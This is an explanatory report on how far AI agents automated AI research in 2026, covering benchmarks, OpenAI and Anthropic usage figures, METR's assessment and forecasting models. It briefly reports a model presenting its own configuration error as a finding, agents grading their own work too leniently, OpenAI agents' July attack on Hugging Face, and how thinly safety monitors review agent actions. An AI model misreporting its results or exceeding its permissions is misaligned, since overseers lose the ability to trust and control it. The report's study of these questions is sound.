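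Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) count this as failure, because an employee would have had to redo the same work. The criteria the models missed also tended to be the harder ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

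*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a new round of tests in November. None of the six models met Epoch's staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

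Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University and his colleagues tested agents on machine learning research. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and \$3,000 to investigate each of the questions behind two conference papers. The papers were unpublished, so the agent could not have found the answers online. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the agent's work 2 out of 6 for one project and 1 out of 6 for the other, according to a *Nature* story republished by 虎嗅网, a Chinese news site.

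The agent did the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck and caught some of its own false statements. But it settled on a hypothesis too early and didn't revisit it when the method failed. It reviewed its own work too leniently, kept narrowing its claims until little was left, and didn't use much of its available time and computing. Some outside experts thought that tighter controls around the model would have fixed some of these problems, and Kapoor's team is still improving the setup.

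### How a high score can coexist with weak research

AI companies can most easily use reinforcement learning to train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, and warned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way. Benchmark designers also need checkable answers, so they tend to test the skills that companies train. Chan and colleagues point out that most current benchmarks test software engineering and not how well models choose research ideas.

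An automatic score that is easy to compute, like the one in Karpathy's autoresearch, also makes up for an agent's poor judgment. Without a score, the agent has to recognize which of its ideas are good, and if it is too lenient with its own work, it will often pick a bad idea.

An agent's strong skills can make up for its weak ones in an average score, but not in a research project. GPT-6 Astra wrote code that ran for the pilot experiment, but it reached the wrong conclusion because of one badly chosen setting. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found the same unevenness on long research tasks, where agents were excellent at engineering optimization but unstable and rarely original.

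### Is the gap closing fast?

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues that AI is already speeding up its own development, that there is no clear bottleneck, and that simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

Recent forecasts of these scores have often been too low. In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Epoch has dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. The score on Epoch's tests rose from 65% with Fable 5.1 to 82% with Fable 5.2 in less than a month, if the two rounds of tests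 are comparable.

The three-month doubling in TasteVal is the strongest evidence that the improvement extends to research judgment. If it continued for a year, the multiplier would grow 16-fold. But the trend covers less than a year of models, on tasks with fast and reliable scoring. Jaffe and Sherburn also warn that it may slow if further gains require new ideas instead of better tuning. There is no comparable trend yet for inventing methods and choosing problems, because the tests are only a few months old.

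## How much of the work at leading AI laboratories do agents now do?

Benchmarks test agents on chosen tasks, but since September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic have also published figures on the agents they use in their own research. By August, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's AI R&D with only high-level supervision. By October, OpenAI's agents were finishing, without any help, nearly half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours. People at both companies still choose the direction of research and decide which models to train and release.

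### Agent time at OpenAI

OpenAI published its first account on September 6 and its second on November 18. At the start of the year, the median researcher used coding agents modestly, and until June the agents ran for fewer total hours than the research staff worked. By mid-August, according to OpenAI, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that this ratio was 5.7 in the November account.

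These totals include agents that work in parallel and subagents, which other agents start. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 agent-workdays equal 24.8 hours of running time. The later figure equals 45.6 hours, the equivalent of almost two agents running day and night for each researcher. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

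Running time is an imperfect measure of work, so the 5.7 figure doesn't mean that agents now do 5.7 times as much work as people. If three agents try to fix the same bug and the researcher throws two of the fixes away, running time overstates their contribution. It understates the contribution of an agent that finishes in ten minutes a job that would take a person all day.

OpenAI also reports the value of the agents' computing at the prices it charges customers. In mid-August the median researcher used more than \$600 worth a day, and the top tenth used more than \$7,000. By October these figures had reached \$2,400 and \$23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The increase may partly reflect more work, but researchers also switched to more expensive models, and the models and the software around them changed. OpenAI doesn't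 pay its own list prices, so its real cost is probably lower than the \$23,000 that Udinmwen (2026) presents as a compute bill in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably take to do them. On tasks of two to four hours, agents succeeded without human intervention 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

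Better models probably explain much of this, but OpenAI warns that researchers may also have changed what they delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If researchers give them equal numbers of each, the success rate is 35%. If researchers learn from experience and make 80% of the tasks easy, it rises to 50% with the same agents. The bias could also go the other way, because people who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

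The outcome of some tasks is also unclear, and OpenAI left these tasks out of its September figures. For example, if agents succeed at 30 tasks out of 100, fail at 35 and have unclear results on the other 35, their success rate on the clear cases is 46%, but the true rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 30% to 65%.

Even so, these results are far below what METR's time horizons might suggest. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, yet eight months later OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks when nobody helped. One possible reason is that researchers' requests, unlike METR's tasks, can leave out something important. OpenAI's measure is also strict, since it doesn't count a task as an unaided success if the agent needed even one correction.

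People routinely correct agents as they work. In the six months before the September account, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks, so the overall success rate was more than twice the rate of success without intervention.

Success also depends on the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). Monitoring suits agents because they can compare a run's logs with known signs of trouble. Serving code has to be fast, correct and compatible with many other parts of a large system, and mistakes may appear only under heavy use.

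The 25% can be reconciled with OpenAI's results on its Jalapeño chip, where AI-written inference code beat the experts' code. Those results covered only selected parts of one model, and a single kernel is much easier to test than a whole serving system.

OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't set a minimum success rate, so a system that often fails at day-long tasks could still qualify if it sometimes completes longer ones. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

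### How Anthropic's index works

Anthropic's index estimates how much of the company's whole AI R&D effort, including work that nobody delegates, is done by AI at each automation level.

To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level, according to IT之家. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned each kind a level from AL0 to AL5. The index gives more weight to tasks that take more human working time.

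In August 2026, AI led 26% of the work, meaning that it worked at AL4 or above, up from below 1% in February. None of the work was at AL5. More than 90% was at AL3 ("AI collaborates", in Anthropic's terms) or above. About 65% was therefore at AL3 itself, so most of the work was still done under close human direction.

The Rundown AI gives an example of the higher level, in which Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, fixed it, tested the fix, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. In August, Anthropic had roughly 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organization Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026).

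The index rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but the amount of work AI did may have grown much less sharply, because an index with a threshold can rise suddenly after gradual progress. If an agent needs five corrections per task in February, three in May and one in August, its work may count as AL3 in February and May but AL4 in August. The index could soon make another large jump for the same reason, because most of the remaining work is only one level below the threshold.

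The share of work that AI leads also depends on how tasks are weighted. "Human working time" could mean the hours each task would take without AI or the hours people now spend on it. Suppose a team has two tasks that each take 20 hours a week, and an agent takes over one of them, leaving a person with an hour of checking. AI then leads 50% of the team's work by the first measure and 1 hour out of 21, or about 5%, by the second.

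A commenter on Redwood Research's blog raises a more basic objection, that any such fraction leaves out how AI changes the work a company does. When agents do small jobs that engineers used to skip, AI's share of the work rises even though people do as much as before.

### Claude grades its own work

Claude did much of the investigating and all of the grading in Anthropic's index. A larger sample would reduce random errors but not a consistent tendency to rate AI's contribution too high or too low.

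A small grading bias could considerably change the estimated share of work led by AI, because so much of the work is close to the line between AL3 and AL4. The true share would be about 32% if the grader placed a tenth of the AL3 work one level too low, and about 20% if it placed a quarter of the AL4 work one level too high.

The estimate may be too high. Agents log everything they do in detail, while an engineer may settle a difficult question during a walk or a meeting and leave no record, so a grader that relies on written records could easily miss the human's contribution. Claude may also judge its own work too favorably, as several research agents have done. But some of Claude's work may also go uncredited in the records, as Anthropic says happens with its code.

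The trend should be more reliable than the level if the same model graded both months under the same instructions. The increase is also far too large for a modest bias to explain. The best check would be for people outside the company to grade a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's answers. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organizations access to internal data so they can monitor measures like this one.

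### What agents do and what people keep

The two companies count different things, but together their figures give a rough picture of the six phases of AI R&D.

| Phase | Current division of work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Mostly people | People set priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model |
| Design | Shared, with people supplying many of the main ideas | OpenAI's researchers criticize agents' research judgment, but credit Codex with helping to find key ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra |
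| Build | Mostly agents, with close direction on harder code | AI writes most of the code, but agents often fail at serving code when they work alone |
| Run | Routine monitoring and repair mostly agents | Agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks without help |
| Analyze | Shared | Agents handle routine checks and plots, but have misread results in outside tests |
| Communicate | Shared, with little published evidence | Agent use at OpenAI grew in every phase between January and August |

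The change in the run phase is visible in how OpenAI's staff get help. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went instead. This is better evidence than running time, because people presumably stopped asking colleagues when agents began to solve their problems.

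High-level planning, in the decide phase, makes up a tiny share of the output of OpenAI's agents. This agrees with OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. But the small share doesn't by itself prove that the agents have little influence on plans, because choosing which of two training recipes gets next month's chips may take one sentence, while the code to carry out the choice may take thousands of lines.

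Design seems to be changing fastest. The researchers OpenAI interviewed said people came up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed within about two months, they said Codex had helped produce important insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. They also complained of "AI slop". One had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. The interviews covered only selected ideas, so they can't show what share of all new ideas comes from AI.

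Pistillo and colleagues instead divide delegation into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. They consider decision-making the least automated, since senior staff still approve major training runs and releases. But they also interpret Anthropic's 26% as evidence that companies are increasingly handing safety assessments and deployment decisions to agents. The index doesn't support that, because work at AL4 can consist entirely of tasks like repairing a pipeline, with a person approving the result.

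Their evidence on review is stronger. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people look at around 50 of those flagged. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that staff check about one record in a million, or fewer. That figure covers only safety monitoring. Engineers also read some of what their own agents produce, so total human review must be higher.

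A second monitoring system at Anthropic checks actions before agents carry them out. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. The low rate could mean that agents rarely attempt harmful actions, or that the monitor misses most of them.

### Measures of activity and measures of progress

A company can easily count agent hours, tokens and experiments, but all of them can increase without its models improving any faster.

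An eight-hour agent run counts the same whether it finds a better training method or repeats an old mistake. The number of agents can also overstate how much work they are doing. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If the company's count of 30,000 agents included waiting ones, only about 6,000 would be working at a given moment.

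A five-minute check and a week-long training run count equally in a tally of experiments. OpenAI's experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company had acquired much more compute, so researchers could have run more experiments even without agents. A higher count can also be a sign of waste if agents make experiments so easy to start that people stop asking whether they need them.

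The amount of compute in use can also stay the same while the work changes. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model, after early signs that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the compute assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved to other models, and the added compute use there offset about 85% of the decline, so total use hardly changed.

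OpenAI instead surveyed its staff to estimate the agents' value. The median respondent among 101 people said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep the best agents for three months. If 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, each person accomplishes about 1.67 times as much. That is a large benefit, but much smaller than 5.7 agent-workdays might suggest. The estimate also relies on a hypothetical choice that respondents wouldn't have to live with.

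Some measures do track the quality of the finished models. In late 2026 both companies published their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that companies rarely share such data. Pretraining loss misses gains from the later reinforcement learning stage. It also falls when a company simply uses more compute, and it doesn't show whether people or agents found an improvement.

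### What companies could measure instead

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published by Chan and colleagues in March 2026, proposes 14 measures, to be used together because each has weaknesses. Several track a company's resources, including how researchers divide their time. If agents have taken over coding, staff should work fewer hours on it and more on planning or checking. Another measure is capital share, the part of research spending that goes to compute and other capital instead of pay. If a company spends \$400 million on compute and \$100 million on research staff, its capital share is 80%. A rise could mean that AI is replacing labor, but it could also mean that chips have become more expensive, so it helps to know how many researchers the company has and what it uses the compute for.

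Other measures, such as staff surveys and randomized trials that compare people with AI, concern capability and speed. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting results separately for safety and for other research, because AI could speed up one more than the other. Safety research may be harder to speed up if its results are harder to measure.

They also want companies to record how AI affects important decisions, what agents have permission to do, how often agents undermine their instructions, and how many errors people miss in review. An increase in the use of AI for high-stakes decisions would be more worrying if reviewers were also finding more defects in its work. A company that reported only the increase in use might appear to be making smooth progress.

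OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish a few measures of this kind. OpenAI estimates that the workweeks its researchers contributed to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. It attributes this to new hires, staff who moved from other work, and the aftermath of its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic published a breakdown of its compute for one week in July, but warned that safety research's share of compute is a poor guide to the effort spent on it, because such research often needs less compute than training large models.

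### How little other companies disclose

Google's best-known figures are the share of its new code that AI writes and the savings from AlphaEvolve. Neither measures how much of Google DeepMind's research is done by agents, how often they succeed, or how much help they need. The usage figures that Pistillo and colleagues cite all come from Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is unclear whether those two companies are ahead of the rest of the industry or just more open about their work.

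The OpenAI and Anthropic figures can't be compared directly, because OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate, while Anthropic's 26% is a share of all R&D work. An agent that succeeded at every task it received would still do only a tenth of the work if people delegated only a tenth. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes the available evidence as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

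Outside access helps only to a degree. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR examined about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures, such as compute use and capital share, confidentially to governments, which could then publish industry-wide totals.

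## How much faster does research go when AI writes the code?

Agents now do much of the coding and monitoring at the leading laboratories, and people do most of the deciding. The work that stays at its old speed limits how much the faster work can help. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made this point about computers with several processors in 1967, and Amdahl's law applies equally well to a researcher's week:

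$$\text{speedup}=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

Here *f* is the share of working time that AI affects, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. As *s* grows without limit, the speedup approaches 1/(1 − *f*), so even instant coding would only double the output of an engineer who spends half her week coding. The maximum speedup is about 1.4 times for someone who spends 30% of their time coding and 5 times for someone who spends 80%.

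Once the engineer codes ten times faster, another tenfold improvement in coding raises her total speedup only from 1.8 to 2.0. Making all her other work 1.3 times faster instead would raise it to 2.3.

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs a fixed mix of coding and other work, but faster coding can change the mix. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a researcher at Anthropic told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. If researchers can run an experiment instead of spending an afternoon arguing about whether an idea would work, extra code helps research more than the law implies.

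### What eight times as much code implies

In July 2026 Kwa tried to work out researcher uplift at Anthropic from the eightfold rise in merged code per contributor. He used production functions, which economists use to relate the inputs of a job to its output. The simplest is the Cobb-Douglas function:

$$Y=C^{\beta}N^{1-\beta}$$

*Y* is research output, *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of everything else a researcher produces, and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. If *C* is multiplied by *M* and *N* stays the same, output is multiplied by *M* to the power β. For example, if coding took half of the time and researchers now produce eight times as much code, output is multiplied by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Each of the three doublings in code adds 41% to output.

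That is above Amdahl's ceiling of 2 because the Cobb-Douglas function lets code partly replace other work. Nobody knows how easily it does so in AI research, so Kwa also used a more general function with an adjustable elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, code and other work are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without the other. At σ = 1 the function is Cobb-Douglas, and at higher values code replaces other work more easily. If researchers divide their time in the most productive way, the uplift *U* and the growth in code *M* are

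$$U=\left[\beta s^{\sigma-1}+(1-\beta)\right]^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}},\qquad M=s^{\sigma}\,U^{1-\sigma}$$

where *s* is again the speedup in coding itself. Setting σ to 0 turns the first equation into Amdahl's law and the second into *M* = *U*, so code output couldn't even triple. Eightfold growth is impossible in that case, unless researchers are producing code they don't need.

For other values of σ, Kwa solved the two equations for *s* and *U*, with *M* = 8 and β = 0.5:

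| σ | Coding speedup | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with σ because two effects nearly cancel. When σ is low, researchers have little use for extra code and move their time to other work. For them to still produce eight times as much code, coding must have become enormously faster, which frees a lot of time. When σ is high, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speedup explains the same eightfold growth, but each extra line is worth more because it replaces other work.

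The cancellation is partly luck, because for small changes around σ = 1 it is exact only when *M* is about 7.4 (*e*²), which is close to 8. Putting the 45 from Anthropic's prospectus into the same equations gives an uplift of 6.7 at σ = 1, but 3.7 at σ = 0.5 and 12.2 at σ = 2. As code output grows, this method determines the uplift less precisely.

The answer also depends heavily on β, the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI. Kwa set it at 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the uplift would be 1.9 if β were 0.3, and 4.3 if it were 0.7. Anthropic could settle the value of β with records of how its staff spent their time in 2024.

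### Is the new code worth as much as the old?

Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR don't accept his conclusion, and their main objections are about the code. AI speeds up writing simple, low-stakes code more than writing code where a mistake would ruin a large experiment. When Kwa modeled the two kinds separately, the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also uses 1.8 times as many lines for the same job, as in METR's small sample from early 2025, the uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1.

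Low-value code could lower the estimated uplift further. Kwa says his colleagues now have agents build things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other. One person redid a project's whole statistical method for a single check. The model accounts for some of this by valuing each extra line less than the one before, but it doesn't account for people who write code because they enjoy it. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as a person's, and half of what is left after adjusting for length is nearly worthless, the eightfold rise shrinks to 2.7-fold and the Cobb-Douglas uplift to 1.6.

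If newcomers to coding, such as salespeople, pull down the average output per contributor, researchers' own output has grown more than eightfold. But the average presumably also includes engineers who build products for customers, and their extra code does little for research.

Kwa's formula counts only AI's help with code. If AI also made the non-coding half of the job 1.3 times faster, the uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. His central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5, and he considers an uplift below 2 unlikely. His confidence that it is at least 2 seems too high, because moderate amounts of padding and low-value code are together enough to bring the figure below that.

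### Adding compute

Faster researchers still have to wait for chips. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested a rough formula for the pace of research:

$$\text{research speedup}=(\text{labor uplift})^{0.55}\times(\text{growth in compute})^{0.45}$$

With compute held fixed, an uplift of 2.8 speeds up research by a factor of about 1.8, and an uplift of 3.5 would double its pace. Compute is also growing, and Kwa notes that tripling it every year speeds up research by a factor of about 1.6 by itself. In his example, eight times the compute and an uplift of 3.5 would make research 5.1 times faster, but AI would account for only a factor of 2.

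OpenAI's records suggest that compute, or something other than coding, already limits the pace of research there. In Grendel1209's reading of them, lines of code per contributor rose about eightfold while experiments per researcher almost leveled off.

The exponents are guesses, and other estimates of how much labor matters are very different. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its staff estimated Claude Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive. The company estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity multiplier roughly ten times as large, or about 40. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explains that a fourfold uplift would mean Anthropic was indifferent between having its AI tools and having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes, with no AI and no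 fatigue. He thought this very unlikely.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) puts the required uplift much lower than Anthropic's 40. Models improve partly because companies use more compute to train them, and AI assistance doesn't speed up that part. Doubling overall progress would therefore require finding better methods perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Cotra assumes that labor and compute for experiments matter about equally in finding those methods, so the uplift has to be the square of that speedup, or about 4 to 9. She raises this to perhaps 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

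By the same reasoning, Kwa's figure implies a smaller speedup for overall progress. If better methods used to account for half to two thirds of all progress, and AI makes them arrive 1.8 times as fast, overall progress is only 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its November 2026 assessment, METR first measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving and then asked how much of the change was due to AI.

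The published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They now rise about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before. Chan and Huamani quote METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as "between October 2023 and October 2025".

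METR had scores for models that Anthropic never released, and it could date them by when most employees got access. These newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier system card, a document Anthropic publishes about each model. Mowshowitz says that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old pace.

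Even with the internal models, the graph has more than one reasonable interpretation. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew it in *dprkay's Shortform* with a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, which also fit the scores well. The difference matters for forecasts because a steeper trend could continue, while a jump from one unusually large or well-trained model might not happen again. dprkay guesses that the pace is now about double the old one but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

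The scale is another source of uncertainty. A rise from 140 to 150 on the index isn't necessarily the same amount of progress as a rise from 150 to 160, because the scale depends on estimates of how difficult the benchmark tasks are compared with each other. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about difficulty give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. The 95% interval leaves this out, since it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Anthropic's models also now score so high on many of the benchmarks that there is little room to measure further gains.

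When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR couldn't determine which of two explanations was right. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models, which would make the combined trend a poor guide to Anthropic. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which would exaggerate the change in its own trend.

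METR's conclusion that progress has roughly doubled also draws on evidence it couldn't publish. Most but not all of the team accepted it, and METR says a true multiplier near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade.

### How much of the acceleration was due to AI?

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is moving at 2.0 times its old rate and AI supplies 80% of the increase, the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old rate without AI. The research speedup, meaning the factor due to AI, is then 2.0 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7.

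METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR gave other factors a larger role in late 2025, when the trend first changed. Of the 11 researchers METR quoted, one named hiring as probably the biggest cause and another named it as one of the two biggest. A third named a different main cause, which the published version identifies only as a "redacted non-AI factor".

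Anthropic could also have given its researchers more chips for experiments. METR's finding about compute concerns model training, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the company had strong reason to expand research compute as AI made its staff faster. With Greenblatt's exponents, tripling the rate at which better methods arrive takes an uplift of 7.4 if compute for experiments stays fixed. If that compute grows as much as labor, tripling both is enough.

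Tadepalli calculates that counting this compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. With the same exponents, when labor and compute grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale), and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. If Anthropic bought the chips only because faster researchers could use them, AI was still the reason for the whole gain. But the lower share is the right one for estimating what better AI would achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

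Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling driven by more AI labor rules out the strongest claims that compute limits research, though the limit could still appear later. Tadepalli's argument also weakens this conclusion. If research compute grew alongside the labor, the doubling is much weaker evidence, because it doesn't show what more labor can do without more compute.

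Cotra also cites informal Slack polls from October as evidence for a large role for AI. Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, close to the 10 times that her calculation requires. The 6.7 from the prospectus's code figure would also fall within her range of 4 to 9. But staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In METR's own survey earlier in the year, people reported a much smaller gain in the value of their work than in its speed. Neither the 12 nor the 6.7 is precise enough to confirm her calculation.

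Outsiders can redraw the index graph, as dprkay did, but they can't check the 80%. Cotra says METR's reasons for attributing most of the current pace to AI were among the material Anthropic redacted. METR listed the material it saw but couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said the details could show competitors how to speed up.

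METR disclosed two other things that bear on its independence. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions. It took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, apart from free use of the company's models.

### What the companies say

In September OpenAI wrote that agents seemed to be "meaningfully accelerating" research, but that progress probably wouldn't keep up with the growth in code and experiments. Its November account added OpenAI ECI, the company's own version of the capability index, to lines of code and experiments as a measure of output. An index is a better measure of progress than either, but as at Anthropic, a steeper trend wouldn't show whether agents, new staff or more compute were responsible.

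Anthropic has committed itself to a threshold, so it has had to say more:

| Date | Source | Stated speedup |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Anthropic, on Mythos Preview | "Well short" of a lasting doubling due to AI |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's public Risk Report | Significant, but below 2 |
| August 2026 | The private version of that report | Just below 2, possibly above |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, on Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
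| November 2026 | METR | About 2 from all causes, about 80% of the increase from AI |

The public report in August compared Anthropic's current pace with its pace without AI help, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). By that measure, "below 2" is consistent with the factor of 1.7 that follows from METR's later figures. METR still thought the public report understated the overall acceleration, according to Chan and Huamani. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

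METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic will meet its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" if its models improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Her view fits METR's central estimates, but because the threshold is based on the fastest earlier rate, a doubling since 2024 and 2025 could still fall short if those years were unusually slow for Anthropic.

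## How do forecasting models turn automation into dates?

A company that has doubled its pace of progress might stay at that pace for years or double it again within months. Forecasters use models to judge which is more likely. Nearly all of these models contain the same loop, in which more capable AI systems can do more of the tasks in AI research, which speeds up the research and makes the systems more capable sooner.

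Suppose a company's models gain 10 points of capability a year when people do all the research, and every 10 points lets AI take over another fifth of the research tasks. AI does its tasks instantly, and people do the rest at their old speed. The first 10 points take 12 months. AI then does 20% of the tasks, so the next 10 points take 9.6 months, and the steps after that take 7.2, 4.8 and 2.4 months. The company reaches full automation in three years instead of five.

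A forecast needs estimates of how quickly the automated share of research rises with capability, how much that speeds up research, and how much the faster research improves capability. The published models differ mainly in which of these estimates they base on measurements and which on judgment.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson built an influential early model of this kind in 2023 at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. His report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measured capability by effective compute, which is the computing used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Doubling the number of chips therefore counts as the same gain as halving the compute that the methods need. The observed inputs were all trends that determine effective compute, namely spending on chips, computing per dollar, and the efficiency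 of training methods.

Davidson relied mostly on judgment to link capability to automation. His best guess was that training an AI able to do all cognitive work would take about 10³⁶ operations with 2020 methods, and that training one able to do a fifth of it would take about 10,000 times fewer. Between those two points, the automated share rises and AI workers join the research on chips and software. He gave roughly even odds that AI would go from doing a fifth of the tasks to doing all of them in under three years.

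If effective compute grows tenfold a year, each tenfold increase in the training requirement delays the result by a year. Nobody could measure that requirement in 2023. Later models keep Davidson's rising share of automated tasks but are meant to base it on what AI systems can already do.

### Extending the time horizon

Chan and colleagues cite a much simpler forecast that leaves out the loop. It extends the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. They say the horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024, which suggests that by mid-2028 AI will be able to do research projects that take several months. They call such extrapolations tentative.

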